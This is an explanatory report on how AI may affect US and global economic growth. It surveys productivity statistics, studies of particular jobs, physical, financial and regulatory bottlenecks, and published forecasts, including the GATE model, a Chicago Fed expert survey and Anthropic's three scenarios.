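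The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that output per hour in US business outside farming grew by 2.4 percent over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. But the bureau had first reported 3.6 percent for that quarter, and the revision of 1.3 percentage points is larger than most estimates of what AI adds in a year.

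| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019–2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but this has only returned growth to its long-run average. The improvement mostly began before companies adopted generative AI, and Carollo and colleagues attribute it to earlier causes. Furman thinks a small gain from AI is starting to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In manufacturing, where machines would need to do physical work, productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the past year.

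Studies of particular jobs find much larger effects. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 percent more problems per hour. Goldman Sachs found gains of around 30 percent in customer support and software development, but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, as reported in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

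The largest credible estimate of AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy is based on workers' reports of how much time it saves them. Alexander Bick of the St. Louis Fed and colleagues calculated in late 2025 that generative AI might have raised US productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. That would be a little under half a percentage point of growth a year, about as much as Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation adds by 2075. Industries where workers reported saving more time also had faster productivity growth.

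The estimate assumes that workers use the time they save to produce more, but they may not. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that users of AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, but their earnings and recorded hours had hardly changed. The records cover only the first two years of chatbots, when the tools were much weaker.

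Evidence from companies is also positive but less precise. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that AI use is widespread but shallow. Executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and higher demand, and less from cost-cutting. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that executives increasingly mention AI when they tell investors about better productivity. Investors have rewarded companies associated with AI, which gives executives a reason to mention it.

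*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) looked for an effect across industries. In the main analysis, AI was associated with higher productivity and lower use of other inputs. The result was less robust under different assumptions about when AI became common in each industry. That is a serious weakness, because industries that adopt new software early may have been improving faster anyway.

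### Why the gains have stayed small

The simplest explanation is that AI can transform some jobs without moving national statistics much, because those jobs are a small share of the economy. Customer-support workers and software developers together earn about 4 percent of US wages. If all of them became 30 percent more productive, total output would rise by only about 0.7 percent, even if nothing else held it back. Mathematicians are a much smaller group, and light use of AI in most other jobs adds little.

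Delay probably matters too. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth then rose in the mid-1990s from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent, and stayed high for a decade. One reason for the lag is that companies have to redesign their work first. Employees who spend a year building a new system add to the hours worked, but statisticians may record no extra output until the system is running. Measured productivity can therefore fall before it rises, which economists call the productivity J-curve. Stephen Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to break through in five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. Messer runs an AI company, and the forecast rests mainly on the claim that each new technology spreads faster than the last.

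Remaining human bottlenecks clearly limit some fields and explain why drug trials and software repairs have not kept up with the steps before them. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that savings on single tasks do not automatically become gains for a firm, because other parts of the work also have to change.

Pay should rise where human work is the bottleneck, but there is little sign in wages that such bottlenecks already hold back the whole economy. Real hourly pay grew by 0.7 percent over the past year, much less than productivity, and workers' share of business output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. However, that share has been slowly falling for more than two decades, partly because large firms have become more powerful. The effect of shortages in a few occupations could also be too small to see in average national pay.

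Poor measurement is probably not hiding a boom. National accounts have no separate line for AI, and they leave out most of the value that people get from free chatbots. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate that the benefit to American consumers, beyond what they paid, was $97 billion in 2024, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. Including the investment that The Overshoot estimates is missing would add 0.4 percent. If the accounts had missed one extra percentage point of growth a year for two years, they would understate annual GDP by about 2 percent, or more than $600 billion.

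So the small share of work that AI does probably explains most of the gap now, with delay and bottlenecks limiting the gains where companies use it heavily. If the limit is delay, today's figures understate what AI can already do, but if it is lasting bottlenecks, even much better AI might add little to growth. Either would keep gains small today, but the data should differ over the next few years.

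| Explanation | What later data should show |
|---|---|
| AI does too little of the work | Heavy users show large gains early, and national productivity rises as use spreads |
| Delay | Firms that adopted AI first pull ahead once they have reorganised, even if their use of AI hardly grows |
| Human bottlenecks | Gains level off even among heavy users, while pay and waiting times rise at the steps people still do |
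| Poor measurement | Better surveys and revised accounts find large benefits that GDP missed |

Some of the best tests will come from single industries. If companies use AI to put many more drugs into trials but regulators approve no more medicines by the mid-2030s than they do now, the trials will have been the bottleneck. In software, repairing flaws faster as AI finds more of them would be a good sign.

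Any effect of AI will take longer to detect in national productivity data. Annual growth commonly differs from its average by more than a percentage point, so it would take about seven years of data to be reasonably sure that the underlying rate had risen by one point. A rise of ten points would be obvious within a year or two. Records linking each firm's AI use to its output could show sooner whether there are smaller effects, especially if they cover the same firms before and after they adopt AI.

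## Limits other than human labour

If machines could do every job that people now do, the growth ceiling would depend on how fast the economy could build more machines and whether it ran short of land, energy, customers or permission. None of these limits clearly rules out growth of 30 percent a year for a decade. But some already slow construction, and together they could keep growth well below that rate for years after machines could do the work.

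### How fast machines could build more machines

The doubling time of an automated economy is the time its factories, power stations and robots take to double their number while also replacing whatever wears out. Growth of 30 percent a year requires a doubling time of 2.6 years.

The price of a robot suggests that doubling could be much faster. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, and so earns back its price in six weeks. However, those earnings buy a second robot only if someone has already built the factory, mined the metal and generated the electricity. An hour of work would also be worth less as robots multiplied.

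Binder therefore counts the whole chain of suppliers, using the input-output data that gave a doubling time of about a year. The data cover 402 US industries in 2017. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Industry reinvests everything it makes | About 1 year | About 100% |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years | Over 41% |
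| The same, without fossil fuels | Nearer 2 years than 1 | 41–59% |
| Industry reinvests half of what it makes | 20 months | 52% |

The last row is probably too optimistic for an economy that serves consumers. Much of America's capital is housing and other long-lived buildings, which consumers need but a machine-building economy could largely do without. If each dollar of capital kept producing about 40 cents of output a year, reinvesting half of output would give growth of 15 percent.

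The economy would also have to start from the machines it has today. In Binder's model of this transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double (19 percent growth a year), then two more to double again. At first, prices of physical goods would rise, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from the research group Forethought, describes an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would be twice as productive, better management of firms would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work. The gain from management is the boldest of these guesses. A tenfold rise would mean growth of 26 percent a year if it took ten years and 12 percent if it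 took twenty.

Robots would then take over the factories, and eventually machines might build things atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start later than rapid progress in AI and to move more slowly. They think robots double in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI software, and that robots take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts explosive industrial growth. It estimates that a power station or advanced factory takes one to three years to build, which fits an industrial doubling time in the same range.

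Robot production is far from this pace. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output across all types of robot doubles about every three years. A shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times what factories make now. If humanoid output also doubled every three years, it would take about 15 years to reach that limit. In Binder's model, production rises to tens of millions of robots within a few years, which would require investors to build the gear factories long before the robots were proven.

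### Shortages that already slow AI

AI companies can already spend money faster than their suppliers can deliver. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that five technology companies now invest more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. Yet the agency has hardly changed its forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030, because suppliers and power grids cannot keep up.

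The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres are on course to double their electricity use by 2030, and those focused on AI to triple theirs, which means growth of about 15 and 25 percent a year respectively. The agency says that shortages of gas turbines, transformers, memory and chip packaging, along with slow approvals and grid connections, limit near-term growth.

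*The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of an International Energy Agency report, gives waiting times of five years for gas turbines, two to three for transformers and one to two for high-end memory. Manufacturers are cautious about adding capacity, presumably because they fear demand will not last. Some companies hope to avoid the grid by generating power on site. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of such plants but are building only 5.6.

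Some delays in connecting to the electricity grid come from rules and outdated procedures. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, batteries and large users waiting to connect. Better equipment on existing lines and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 of those gigawatts connect in the near term.

A shortage of electricity would limit physical industry more than digital workers. If software efficiency doubles each year and AI's electricity supply grows by 25 percent, AI can do 2.5 times as much work each year as the year before. Steelmaking cannot improve nearly that fast. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) says it thinks investment in relieving the bottlenecks could allow faster growth after 2030.

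Machine labour would ease some of these shortages, since robots could staff turbine factories and build power lines, but it would not by itself shorten the wait for a permit.

### Land, minerals and heat

A finite planet limits how large an economy can become, but growth can be fast until the economy reaches that limit. Minerals are a weak constraint, because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output. If extracting every mineral became ten times as expensive, mining would take roughly another 9 percent of output. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could replace it, but the economy would then take longer to double.

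Land could matter sooner, depending on how easily other things can replace it. Suppose land receives 5 percent of income and the amount in use never changes. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and everything else is 0.5, output can rise at most 20-fold, a limit the economy would reach in 11 years at 30 percent annual growth. If σ is 0.3, the limit is only 3.6-fold. But people can use land more intensively in many ways, such as with taller buildings and higher crop yields, and they could also use more of it, since most deserts are nearly empty.

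Heat sets a firmer limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it warms. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when this waste heat would boil the oceans. Their formula gives the energy use, D, that would eventually warm the Earth to a temperature T:

D = P × [(T/T₀)⁴ − 1]

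P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 6,000 times the energy people now use. T₀ is today's average surface temperature. Both temperatures are in kelvin, so today's 15°C is 288. Warming the surface by 3°C would take about 256 times as much energy as people use now, and heating it to the boiling point of water would take about 11,000 times as much.

| Growth in energy use per year | Time to 3°C of warming | Time to boiling point |
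|---|---|---|
| 3% | 190 years | 315 years |
| 15% | 40 years | 67 years |
| 30% | 21 years | 35 years |
| 100% | 8 years | 13 years |

These times assume that energy use grows steadily from today's level, that the greenhouse effect and the share of sunlight the Earth reflects stay the same, and that the energy comes from sources that add new heat, such as nuclear fusion. Solar power adds much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But all the sunlight reaching the Earth is only about 8,600 times today's energy use, so solar power would postpone the limit by a few doublings of energy use at most.

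At today's growth rates, the limit is centuries away. Nachtrieb and Smith argue that AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3 to 15 percent a year. That could not happen quickly, because AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and would first have to account for a large share of the total. A fully automated economy whose output grew 30 percent a year could reach the limit much sooner. It would take about two decades if energy use grew as fast as output, and about four if energy use doubled half as often as output.

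In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for an industry that doubles every week. If it started at today's total energy use, such an industry would warm the Earth by 3°C after eight weeks. Growth that fast could not last long unless most of the industry moved into space.

Expanding into space would not allow endless growth either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy that assumes energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold a century. At that rate, people would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after 400 years, the Sun's entire output after 1,350 and the output of every star in the galaxy after 2,500. The essay also extends a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, then in 3,000 years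 each atom in the galaxy would have to support one person's present standard of living. At 30 percent annual growth, the economy would reach that point in just over 500 years.

Growth must therefore eventually slow to almost nothing. But the calculations are of very little use for estimating the ceiling this century, because they allow 256-fold growth, or eight more doublings.

### Customers and credit

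An automated economy might also run short of customers. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, that automation could shrink the consumer market that makes innovation profitable.

In a model in BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), productivity can stall for lack of demand even though the technology could go further. Automation moves income from workers, who spend most of each extra dollar, to the owners of machines, who save more. Investment becomes a larger share of output and consumption a smaller one. But most machines are worth building only if consumers will eventually buy what they make, so firms that expect a smaller market may decide that automating the next task would be unprofitable.

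Whether automation shrinks the consumer market depends on how much it raises output and how much of their income owners spend. Suppose workers spend 95 percent of their income and owners spend 50 percent. If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 10 percent, consumption falls from 77 to about 55 percent of output. The consumer market then grows only if automation raises output by more than 41 percent. If owners spend only 5 percent of their income, output has to more than quadruple for the market to grow.

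*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on the economist Alex Imas's website, describes an even worse case. If most people have no money to buy what machines make, and the machines' owners already have all they want, firms cut production and output falls. This depends mainly on people's preferences, since the owners would have to be satisfied with consuming far less than the machines could provide and be unwilling to give the rest away.

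Demand seems unlikely to set the ceiling for long. A firm that automates keeps all of its cost savings but loses only a tiny part of the spending that its former workers cut, so competition pushes firms to automate even when they would jointly prefer not to. Governments can also tax owners and give the money to people who will spend it. In the example, moving a tenth of output this way would raise consumption by 4.5 percent of output. Governments may also buy the output themselves, especially if they are competing to build weapons.

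Weak demand would show up as idle factories, falling prices and low interest rates. The AI boom has so far raised interest rates and the price of memory chips, so a lack of customers is not limiting it today. The BIS mechanism could still become important if machines take over most work, particularly in countries that do little to share the gains.

A lack of credit could stop construction much sooner. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected AI companies to need more money than their operations bring in, and to borrow the rest, increasingly from private lenders instead of banks. By October, Eren (2026) found in *Building AI on credit* that companies were financing a rising share of the spending with long-term debt and complex arrangements that keep borrowing off their balance sheets. Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the financial system moderate, but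 thought the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings.

The equipment has to earn money quickly because it soon becomes obsolete. A company that borrows $100 at 8 percent to buy chips that last five years must earn about $25 a year from them, after running costs, to repay the loan. If the chips last only three years, it must earn about $39 a year. If customers took a few years longer than expected to reorganise their work around AI, some borrowers would fail and construction would slow, even if the technology eventually proved worth the money. Many railway companies had similar trouble in the 19th century and went bankrupt, but other owners ran trains on their tracks. Chips would lose most of their value before a new owner could use them.

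### Regulation and resistance

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Dourado argues that the largest industries grow slowly because of obstacles that better software does not remove. Land-use rules restrict housing, clinical trials make new medicines expensive, and energy and transport projects struggle to get approval. Dourado argues that productivity stagnated while information technology improved so much because computers, the internet and smartphones did little about these obstacles. According to *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a summary of the essay, Dourado once wrongly expected the internet to break American estate agents' hold on house sales.

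Suppose industries like these make up 40 percent of spending and cannot expand at all, while everything else becomes free and unlimited. If σ is 0.5, total output can rise at most 2.5-fold, or 6.3 percent a year over 15 years. If σ is 0.3, output can rise by only about half. Dourado's argument therefore allows growth well above 2 percent for a while, but not explosive growth.

One reply is that a lightly regulated industry could grow large enough to raise total growth by itself. An industry that makes up 1 percent of GDP and grows by 30 percent a year would, after ten years, make up about a tenth of the economy and add three percentage points to annual growth. Semiconductors might do this if people found enough uses for AI. The weak-link problem would still apply, because the industry's share of spending would rise only if customers kept buying much more as prices fell.

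Another reply is that countries will compete to drop the rules. Binder argues that if one American state banned robots, factories would move to the next, and that if the United States held back, China would gain a far larger industrial base. The incentive would be strong, because a country growing by 30 percent a year would overtake a rival ten times its size in under ten years if the rival grew by 2 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think that preventing explosive growth would take lasting coordination between countries, and control over many companies and individuals as AI becomes cheaper to train.

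The argument that competition will remove restrictions has less support from past experience than it seems to. Cities with high wages have restricted housing for decades while other places built freely, and many countries turned away from nuclear power without any treaty requiring them to. The voters who wanted these restrictions did not bear most of the losses. But a national ban on automated factories could threaten a country's military security, which restricting housing did not do, so competition would probably defeat such a ban within a decade or two. It might leave rules on medicine, housing and schools in place for much longer.

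Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously as an objection than the claim that people will refuse goods made by AI. They think people who make that claim underestimate what a machine able to do any human job could offer. They fairly complain that critics never quantify physical limits, but the heat calculation does quantify one. That limit leaves room for explosive growth, but perhaps for only 20 years.

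People can also slow the adoption of AI without passing any law. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* points to universities, where faculty meetings give reason to doubt that AI will change much soon, and to employees who hate the technology. If organisations that are slow to adopt AI keep a large share of spending, they will limit growth more as the rest of the economy speeds up.

### Keeping people in charge

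People may also keep some decisions for themselves, even if machines could make them faster. One reason to do so, given by Binder, is that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, but a state with automated factories and armies would need them for neither. Voters might accept slower growth to keep control.

Human review would take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the past century's events happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

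Oversight need not keep growth low. If an automated economy could double in 12 months, and people spent another 12 months reviewing plans before each doubling, it would still grow by 41 percent a year. If each review took nearly 20 months, growth would still be about 30 percent a year.

The number of qualified reviewers could also limit growth. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move into the remaining tasks. By the same reasoning, if oversight took 1 percent of today's work, production could grow 100-fold. But if only one worker in ten was able to do that oversight, such as judging whether a reactor design or a new drug was safe, the limit would be tenfold. Growth could continue past that point only if each reviewer approved more at once, and so checked each decision less closely.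 Unlike the usual human bottlenecks, people could remove this one whenever they chose.

### One bottleneck among many

Magnus Vinding doubts that replacing human thought would have such large effects. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* distinguishes an individual's mental abilities from the broader ability to achieve goals, which also depends on tools and organisation. In one model, human mental ability is by far the main constraint on progress, so growth explodes once machines surpass it. In the other, which Vinding finds more plausible, mental ability is one bottleneck among many, and growth continues roughly on its present path even if AI surpasses people at every mental task.

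Vinding's main evidence is that human brains have not improved in 20,000 years, yet almost all economic growth has happened in that time. Some people who lived more than 20,000 years ago had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. The stock of tools and shared knowledge changed instead. If engines or telecommunications had vanished in 1950, growth would have turned negative until people rebuilt them. Some tools also have little room left to improve. Large electric motors are already around 90 percent efficient, and messages cross the world at close to the speed of light.

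The brain evidence leaves out population. The world's population was thousands of times larger in 1500 than in 20,000 BCE, so the total amount of human thought grew enormously even though each brain stayed the same. Many technologies are also far from their physical limits. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a heat pump could in theory deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, but today's deliver about four. Crops turn only about 0.1 percent of the energy in sunlight into food.

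A more basic problem is that an input can be essential without being scarce. The economy of 1950 could not have run without engines, but it could build as many more as it was willing to pay for, which it could not do with workers. If machines replaced people in both thinking and physical work, they could make nearly everything on Vinding's list of bottlenecks. Binder's tables include hundreds of these inputs, each at the amount industry uses, and still give a doubling time of one to two years.

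Vinding's view is more convincing if AI can think but cannot yet do most physical work, because machines, mines and laboratories would still need human workers. The tables could also miss narrow shortages, since they group the precision gears that now limit robot production under a category as broad as machinery. If there were many such shortages and each took a year or two to fix, growth could stay far below Binder's estimate for a long time. But growth could stay near 2 percent permanently only if at least one shortage were impossible to fix.

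The table lists the limits in roughly the order in which growth would reach them, assuming that machines become able to do all human work within the next few decades.

| Limit | When it would start to matter | Growth it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Power equipment, grids and chip parts | Already does | About 15% a year in data centres' electricity use until 2030 |
| Rules on housing, energy, transport and medicine | Already do | Up to 2.5 times today's output, if 40% of spending cannot expand and σ is 0.5 |
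| Credit | Whenever AI earnings disappoint lenders | Little new building until earnings recover |
| Human oversight | Once machines work faster than people can check | Over 30% a year, if reviews add less than 20 months to each doubling |
| Time to build factories and robots | The first years of full automation | About 19% a year in electricity at first, then 40% or more |
| Consumer demand | After most income has moved to owners | Depends on taxes and on how much owners spend |
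| Land | After output has grown 4- to 20-fold | Depends on how intensively people can use it |
| Waste heat | After energy use has grown about 250-fold | Almost none on Earth, unless energy use per unit of output keeps falling |

The order of these limits is least certain in the middle. Demand might never fall short if a government taxed owners heavily, and oversight could be the tightest limit from the start if a government insisted on checking every new factory.

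## Scenarios, forecasts and bets on faster growth

Growth forecasts depend on judgments about how fast AI will improve and how much each remaining limit will constrain growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. These forecasts reflect informed people's beliefs or a model's assumptions, and do not test whether the mechanisms in the models work.

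*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the highest from GATE, a model built by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI. The others include forecasts by the bank Goldman Sachs, by Martin Baily and co-authors, and by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

| Forecast | Result | Main assumption |
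|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP growth up 0.07 points a year | AI takes over or assists with 4.6 percent of US tasks within ten years |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Productivity growth up 1.5 points a year for ten years | AI could do up to a quarter of current work, with no help from robots |
| Baily and co-authors, 2023 | Output nearly doubles in 20 years | Office and other cognitive workers become 30 percent more productive, and innovation speeds up |
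| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Growth of about 18 percent a year | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | Growth of 30 percent a year by 2035 | Investors put over a tenth of world output into computing |

### What experts forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about growth conducted for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

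The median economist expected the US economy to grow 2.5 percent a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. That is somewhat more than most government and private forecasters expect, but well within the range of recent decades.

People also forecast growth under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

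| Group | Main forecast for 2045–2049 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Growth of 3.5 percent is remarkably low for an economy where machines have outperformed people at most work for 15 years. Economists most often attributed it to slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

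The survey counted a capability only if AI could match people's cost and reliability. Machines that only match a worker's cost can still be too expensive for rapid growth, which helps to explain the low figure of 3.3 percent for the first years. This explains the low figures for the 2040s much less well, because computing would probably be far cheaper by then.

The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Under rapid progress, the typical economist put a one-in-ten chance on growth above 7 percent a year in 2045–2049, and the same chance on growth below 1 percent. When Karger and colleagues pooled the AI experts' answers, they got about a one-in-ten chance of growth above 10 percent.

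The survey may lean towards moderate answers. Only 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues invited finished it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group they chose for being well known. The survey page displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards them. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their sample may have missed the people who expect the most extreme progress.

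### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded from the published forecasts that people disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists would expect much faster growth if they shared the technologists' expectations of AI.

Karger and colleagues, by contrast, found that differences in the odds the economists gave to rapid AI progress accounted for only 0.3 percent of the variance, or spread, in their growth forecasts for 2025–2029. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty, and another 16 percent came from economists expecting different growth from the same AI progress. The results for 2045–2049 were similar.

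The method slightly understates disagreement about AI because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. If two economists disagree about which of those is more likely, the method counts that as disagreement about economics. But growth differs by only about 0.6 percentage points between the two scenarios, so separating them would shift perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the variance from economics to AI.

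A bigger limitation is that the result depends on who answered. Economists in the survey expect rapid AI to add only about one point to growth. If one of them raised the probability of rapid AI from 10 to 30 percent, their overall growth forecast would rise by about 0.2 points. For someone who expected rapid AI to bring 20 percent growth, the same change would add about 3.5 points. Disagreement about the probability of rapid AI would therefore affect growth forecasts far more in a group of such people.

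Acemoglu's forecast shows how the two kinds of disagreement combine. He assumes that AI can help with 20 percent of tasks, that using it will be profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years, and that each use saves 27 percent of the labour cost. On these assumptions, AI would raise TFP by 0.71 percent over the decade. If firms used AI for all the tasks it can help with, the gain would be about 3 percent. If AI could also do every other task in the economy, the gain would be about 15 percent, or 1.4 percent a year.

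So even with complete automation, this calculation gives growth far below the 18 percent a year that Korinek and Suh forecast. The rest of the gap comes from how much cheaper AI makes each task, which is partly a question about AI, and from whether investment can keep increasing the number of machines, which is a question of economics.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts many of these assumptions into one model of the US economy. It attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. They published the paper through the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic.

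In the model, output requires many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between them. AI affects only cognitive work, defined as the management, professional, sales and office jobs that employ 62 percent of American workers. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and differ in what happens by the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
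| Share of people's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
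| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of work done with AI. Korinek and colleagues put it at 1.4 percent in mid-2026. Three and a half years later, it reaches 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one, or about 21 times the mid-2026 share.

The gain in TFP is roughly that share times the gain on each task times labour's 60 percent share of income. In the substantial scenario this is 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.6, or about 3 percent, where 0.45 is the logarithm of a 57 percent gain. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms buy more equipment once it can do more of the work. In the extreme scenario TFP is 13 percent higher and the capital stock 56 percent larger, and the extra capital adds more to output than the gain in TFP does.

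Growth of 15 percent would not last, because people would still have to do all the physical work. If AI did every cognitive task at no cost, the model's equations imply output would be about 5.7 times what it would have been without AI. If growth continued at the same pace after the extreme scenario, the economy would reach that level in about 11 years. The extreme scenario is therefore a very fast rise to a higher level of output, which unautomated tasks would still limit.

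#### If capital is harder to add

How quickly the economy can add equipment makes a large difference. Korinek and colleagues assume that each 1 percent rise in the return on capital increases the amount of capital by 3 percent. They call this response relatively high for a five-year period, but think it reasonable because companies can build data centres in a year or two and raise money for them worldwide.

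| Extra capital for each 1 percent rise in its earnings | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 21% | 9% lower |
| 3% | 8.3% | 32% | 10% higher |
| 6% | 9.1% | 37% | 18% higher |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 43% | 30% higher |

If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and they take so much of the gain that the average wage is lower than it would have been without AI. Waiting times for turbines and transformers are a reason to take the top row seriously, at least for the next few years.

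#### Why faster research adds so little

In the extreme scenario, AI's effect on research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. AI does not change research's share of GDP, so it raises research spending only as much as it raises GDP, by about a third. That lifts the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year. Even if research stayed a third larger for good, the stock of ideas would end up only about 10 percent larger than it would otherwise be, because ideas get harder to find.

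The effect is small mostly because research expands so little. If AI instead quadrupled research, which is possible in chemistry and biology according to Anthropic's study of scientists, the same equation implies that ideas would grow by 6.7 percent a year at first.

The model also has no feedback from research to automation, so better ideas make workers more productive but don't help AI take over more tasks. Korinek and colleagues set the pace of automation by hand, and say this probably makes their estimate of the research effect too low. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, reports that more than one outside reviewer made the same criticism.

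Robotics is the most important of the other omissions. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because robots could change the results after that. They also leave out financial crises and any fall in demand as workers lose their jobs. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what AI was already doing.

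#### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect of AI, then ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI. That implies average growth of about 3.7 percent a year over 2025–2029. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth for those years directly, the median forecast was 2.4 percent.

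The surveys had different respondents, and the later one followed several months of rapid progress. Still, people may not connect what they expect AI to do with what they expect of the economy. Or they may be allowing for obstacles the model leaves out.

### Why GATE's growth is faster

In the GATE model, more computing power makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in the model may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth of 30 percent a year requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

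At the same level of automation, growth in GATE is not far from growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where AI does 30 percent of people's work and growth is 15 percent. The comparison is loose because GATE's results vary with its settings. Cunningham also quotes 12 percent growth with 40 percent of tasks automated.

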